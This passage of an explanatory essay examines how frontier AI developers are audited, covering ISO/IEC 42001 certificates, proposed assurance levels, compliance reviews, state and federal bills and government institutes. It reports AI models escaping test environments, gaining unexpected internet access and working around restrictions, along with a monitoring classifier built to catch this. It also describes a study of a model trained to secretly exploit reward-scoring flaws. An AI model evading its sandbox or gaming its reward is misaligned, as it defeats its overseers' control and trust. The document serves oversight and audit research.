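After these break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, since that model was supposed to be online and was filling in an ordinary web form. After the October findings, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring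 reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing Claude's training to make the model less likely to work around a restriction when it cannot complete a task.

In DO-178C's terms, Anthropic had kept the evidence, but for months nobody examined it for the right problem. Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was gathering transcripts to show to METR. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a plan, which the company calls "eyes on everything", to collect records of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them. The policy did not require Anthropic to reach that goal before running tests on the open internet.

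## Who is trained and able to check AI developers

Anthropic's discovery of the January break-in suggests that an outside review can help before the reviewer has read anything. But reviewers must also be able to judge what they read, including methods the developer chose itself. Aviation has experienced engineers for this, including designated engineering representatives, and even they disagree. Far fewer people have experience judging frontier AI developers, and there is no settled way to train more.

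### Certificates for AI management

The main international certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it runs its AI work. The organisation has to:

- adopt an AI policy and decide which activities the system covers;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society;
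- make particular staff responsible for the work;
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what went wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and incident reporting. A company can leave some out if it justifies the decision.

The company pays a certification body to check all this. The body's auditors first read the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

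A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certification bodies. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, so that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop or use AI (ISO, 2025). According to the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), certifying them is a new market in which auditors need specific competence criteria. The standard came out in July 2025, 19 months after the one it supports. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic already had certificates by then. Google and Microsoft have also obtained them for some of their AI products.

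BSI, PECB and other companies sell courses for lead auditors. A typical course lasts about five days and ends with an exam. Students learn to plan an audit, interview staff and compare records with the standard, but not how to elicit dangerous abilities from a model.

The certificate is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses its own tests. Suppose the company's procedure calls for two days of testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. An auditor can confirm that staff spent two days on the tests and that a manager read the results, but the standard sets no minimum testing time. This is like checking DO-178C's objectives for planning and quality assurance but skipping most of the technical ones.

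Anthropic obtained its certificate about a year before the earliest break-in. The break-ins do not show that the certifier did a bad job, because a management audit would not normally test whether a particular evaluation environment is really offline. But a customer who saw the certificate could easily think that someone had checked this.

### What a frontier audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much deeper examination, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the developer's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits.

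The audit would cover the whole company, because auditors can assess one model accurately and still misjudge the danger the company poses. The company may use a riskier version internally than the one they tested. It may add a tool or loosen a filter soon after the audit. Or it may secure its public service but poorly protect the servers that store the model's weights, in which case a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors examined.

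The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
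| AAL-2 | Months | Key systems in more depth, safety documents, decision records and staff from several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

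Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year with some investment, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That result depends on the testers' skill as much as on the model. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure, which would expose carelessness but probably not determined fraud.

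Finding qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than money. At 20 major releases a year, AAL-1 audits of every model would cost $6 million to $12 million, which is little compared with the cost of training the models. But an audit needs experts in AI evaluation, security and governance, and sometimes in a field such as biology. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists from several organisations. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in frontier companies. The proposal would bar them from leading an audit of a company they partly own, but might let them help if they disclosed the shares.

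In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts and depended on the developer's goodwill.

Auditors with full access would still need criteria for judging developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of accepting the developer's. This would make auditors more independent, but two of them could reach different verdicts on the same company, as FAA offices did on similar projects.

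Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from compulsory audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, though they are frank about what the cheaper audits would miss.

### Checking a company against its own framework

Third-party compliance reviews are more modest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) defines them as independent assessments of whether a company complies with its own safety framework. An adequacy review has the harder task of judging whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are good enough to control the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

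A reviewer can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model. Such a review could have found the late tests and the missing elicitation techniques that Anthropic later disclosed. But a company that promised very little would pass easily. If the framework was ambiguous, as OpenAI's was about GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would have to choose an interpretation, and the company paying for the review would have an interest in which one they chose.

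The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed earlier that year with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, which includes following their published frameworks. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report significant departures and conflicts of interest and sign the results.

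SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but AI auditors mostly don't. Four trade groups opposing a California bill to register AI auditors called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. These groups represent companies that other laws might require to be audited, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, also write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist.

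Massachusetts may require more than a compliance review. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state's Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such requirement. In early December negotiators were still trying to reconcile the two versions, and the bill will lapse if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

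### Whether evaluators should need a licence

If the law requires an audit, someone has to decide who may perform it. California's SB 813 began as a much stronger bill than the one that passed. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over harm the model caused, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had lobbied for this protection and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

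The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 has no such presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise and independence, and propose the tests and methods they would use. Developers do not have to hire these organizations. A court can consider an audit when someone sues over harm, but the audit does not settle the case. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

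California will judge whether an auditor is competent without specifying what the auditor measures. An earlier draft of the law would have had a seven-member commission write standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the necessary expertise in every industry that uses AI. The final law instead calls for working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

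In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under their discussion draft from June, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those who broke the rules. Twice a year, a verifier would check whether each large developer was obeying the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate, though there is no agreed way yet to judge adequacy.

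Anthropic appeared to support something similar. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI regulation should resemble the FAA's, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, and the company's policy framework suggested exploring a licensing system. But in October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would only have to register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

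Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer that wants a quick release has little reason to hire the strictest evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. An official who wanted to block a model might therefore depend on evidence from the most lenient bidder.

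Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion. He said the company would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

There is a reasonable case against strict licensing now. A regulator would have to know what a good auditor does, and an exam based on today's benchmarks could exclude people with better methods. If only a handful of firms were licensed, developers might also wait months for an audit. These are reasons to keep the licence simple, but not to let evaluators certify themselves. A regulator could require lead auditors to own no shares in the client, disclose their methods and have relevant experience, without endorsing any particular test.

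### Who pays and what auditors judge

The table compares who would pay under each proposal, what auditors could see and what they would judge the developer against.

| Proposal | Who pays | Access | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier audits (AAL-1 to AAL-4) | Often the developer at first, somebody else from AAL-3 | From a model's interface up to everything | The developer's policies, the law and best practice |
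| Voluntary compliance reviews | The developer that commissions the review | What the developer agrees to provide | The developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All material reasonably necessary | The law, including the duty to follow the framework |
| California SB 813 | The developer may pay market rates | Not fixed by the law | Measures the verifier proposes |
| June draft of the FRONTIER Act | The developer hires the verifier | Unredacted material, staff and records | The law, and whether safeguards are adequate |
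| Anthropic's June framework | Possibly government or a pooled fund | Unredacted risk report, the most capable models and answers to questions | The developer's own risk report |

SB 813 and Anthropic's leaked draft both let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This prevents the crudest form of bribery, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

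The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, and would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors might take on other work or that AI might need a higher limit. They also want progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors with money that does not come directly from the companies they audit.

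Developers could all pay into a pooled fund for audits, and a public body would assign an auditor to each developer. A developer could not punish a strict auditor by hiring another. However, the public body would need to know enough to choose auditors well, and it might have to assign the same few firms repeatedly.

### What governments can check themselves

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the public bodies, because it can demand nearly as much access as an AAL-3 auditor would get. But overseeing one company continuously for several years could occupy many of the Office's roughly 40 AI safety staff, so it will probably need outside experts for much of the detailed work.

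Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical experience but weaker powers. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, but the government set it up in 2023 without a legal right to demand access to models. Developers have let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes have tried deeper access in a few projects, such as reading a model's reasoning and the company's internal documents. In another trial, Anthropic and the British institute used secure hardware to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

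The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began with voluntary testing agreements. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July.

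Thirty days is enough for something like an AAL-1 audit. However, The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the officials' tests are any good, and developers cannot learn from them what evidence would be enough. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, but he calls their use of this power ad hoc and wants a formal procedure that companies can quickly challenge in court.

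The British government also wants to build a private assurance profession. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later support professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with assessors' ethics and skills makes sense while methods are changing, because an assessor can learn a new test much faster than a committee can revise a standard. But even honest assessors need technical guidance that a code of ethics doesn't provide, such as how many attempts a jailbreak test needs.

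### The firm's word or an untested checklist

Suppose a law required developers to show that skilled testers cannot get a model to take over a defended company network. An assessor who could not judge the testers' skill could still check that the report was complete and signed, but the developer would in effect decide what "skilled" meant, and therefore what objective it had to meet.

An ISO certificate depends on the AI developer's own risk criteria, and a compliance review depends on the developer's own framework. An AAL-1 auditor runs some independent tests but accepts most of what the developer says about itself.

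A larger auditing market could create a different problem, an unofficial checklist for developers. Consultants already sell ready-made policies and forms for ISO/IEC 42001. A consultant whose documents satisfied one auditor has an incentive to sell them again, and an auditor with a week's training may welcome a familiar layout. If annual audits become compulsory before many people know how to do them, the first few successful reports could become the template for the rest. That checklist would lack the public debate and long record of use behind DO-178C's list of activities.

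Shared templates can be useful. In the 1999 survey, most companies closely followed DO-178B's document outlines, and newcomers to any standard need examples. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a standard or a defined set of expectations. But auditors might adopt a template because it is convenient, before anyone has checked whether it helps them identify unsafe models. Developers could also learn to satisfy the template, much as they can train a model on a known test.

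For now, relying on the firm's word is a more serious risk than using a poor template, because so few people can challenge what the firm says. A poor template is easier to correct than a company's private judgement because outsiders can read the template and researchers can test it.

Researchers can also test auditors by planting a fault for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model, and three found the aim. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

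Four teams are too few to prove much, and the teams knew they should look for something wrong. But a licensing body could use the same exercise as an exam, and could test whether a popular template helps by giving it to half the candidates. The result also raises doubts about AAL-1, the level Brundage and colleagues recommend as a starting point, because its auditors don't get the weights or the training data either.
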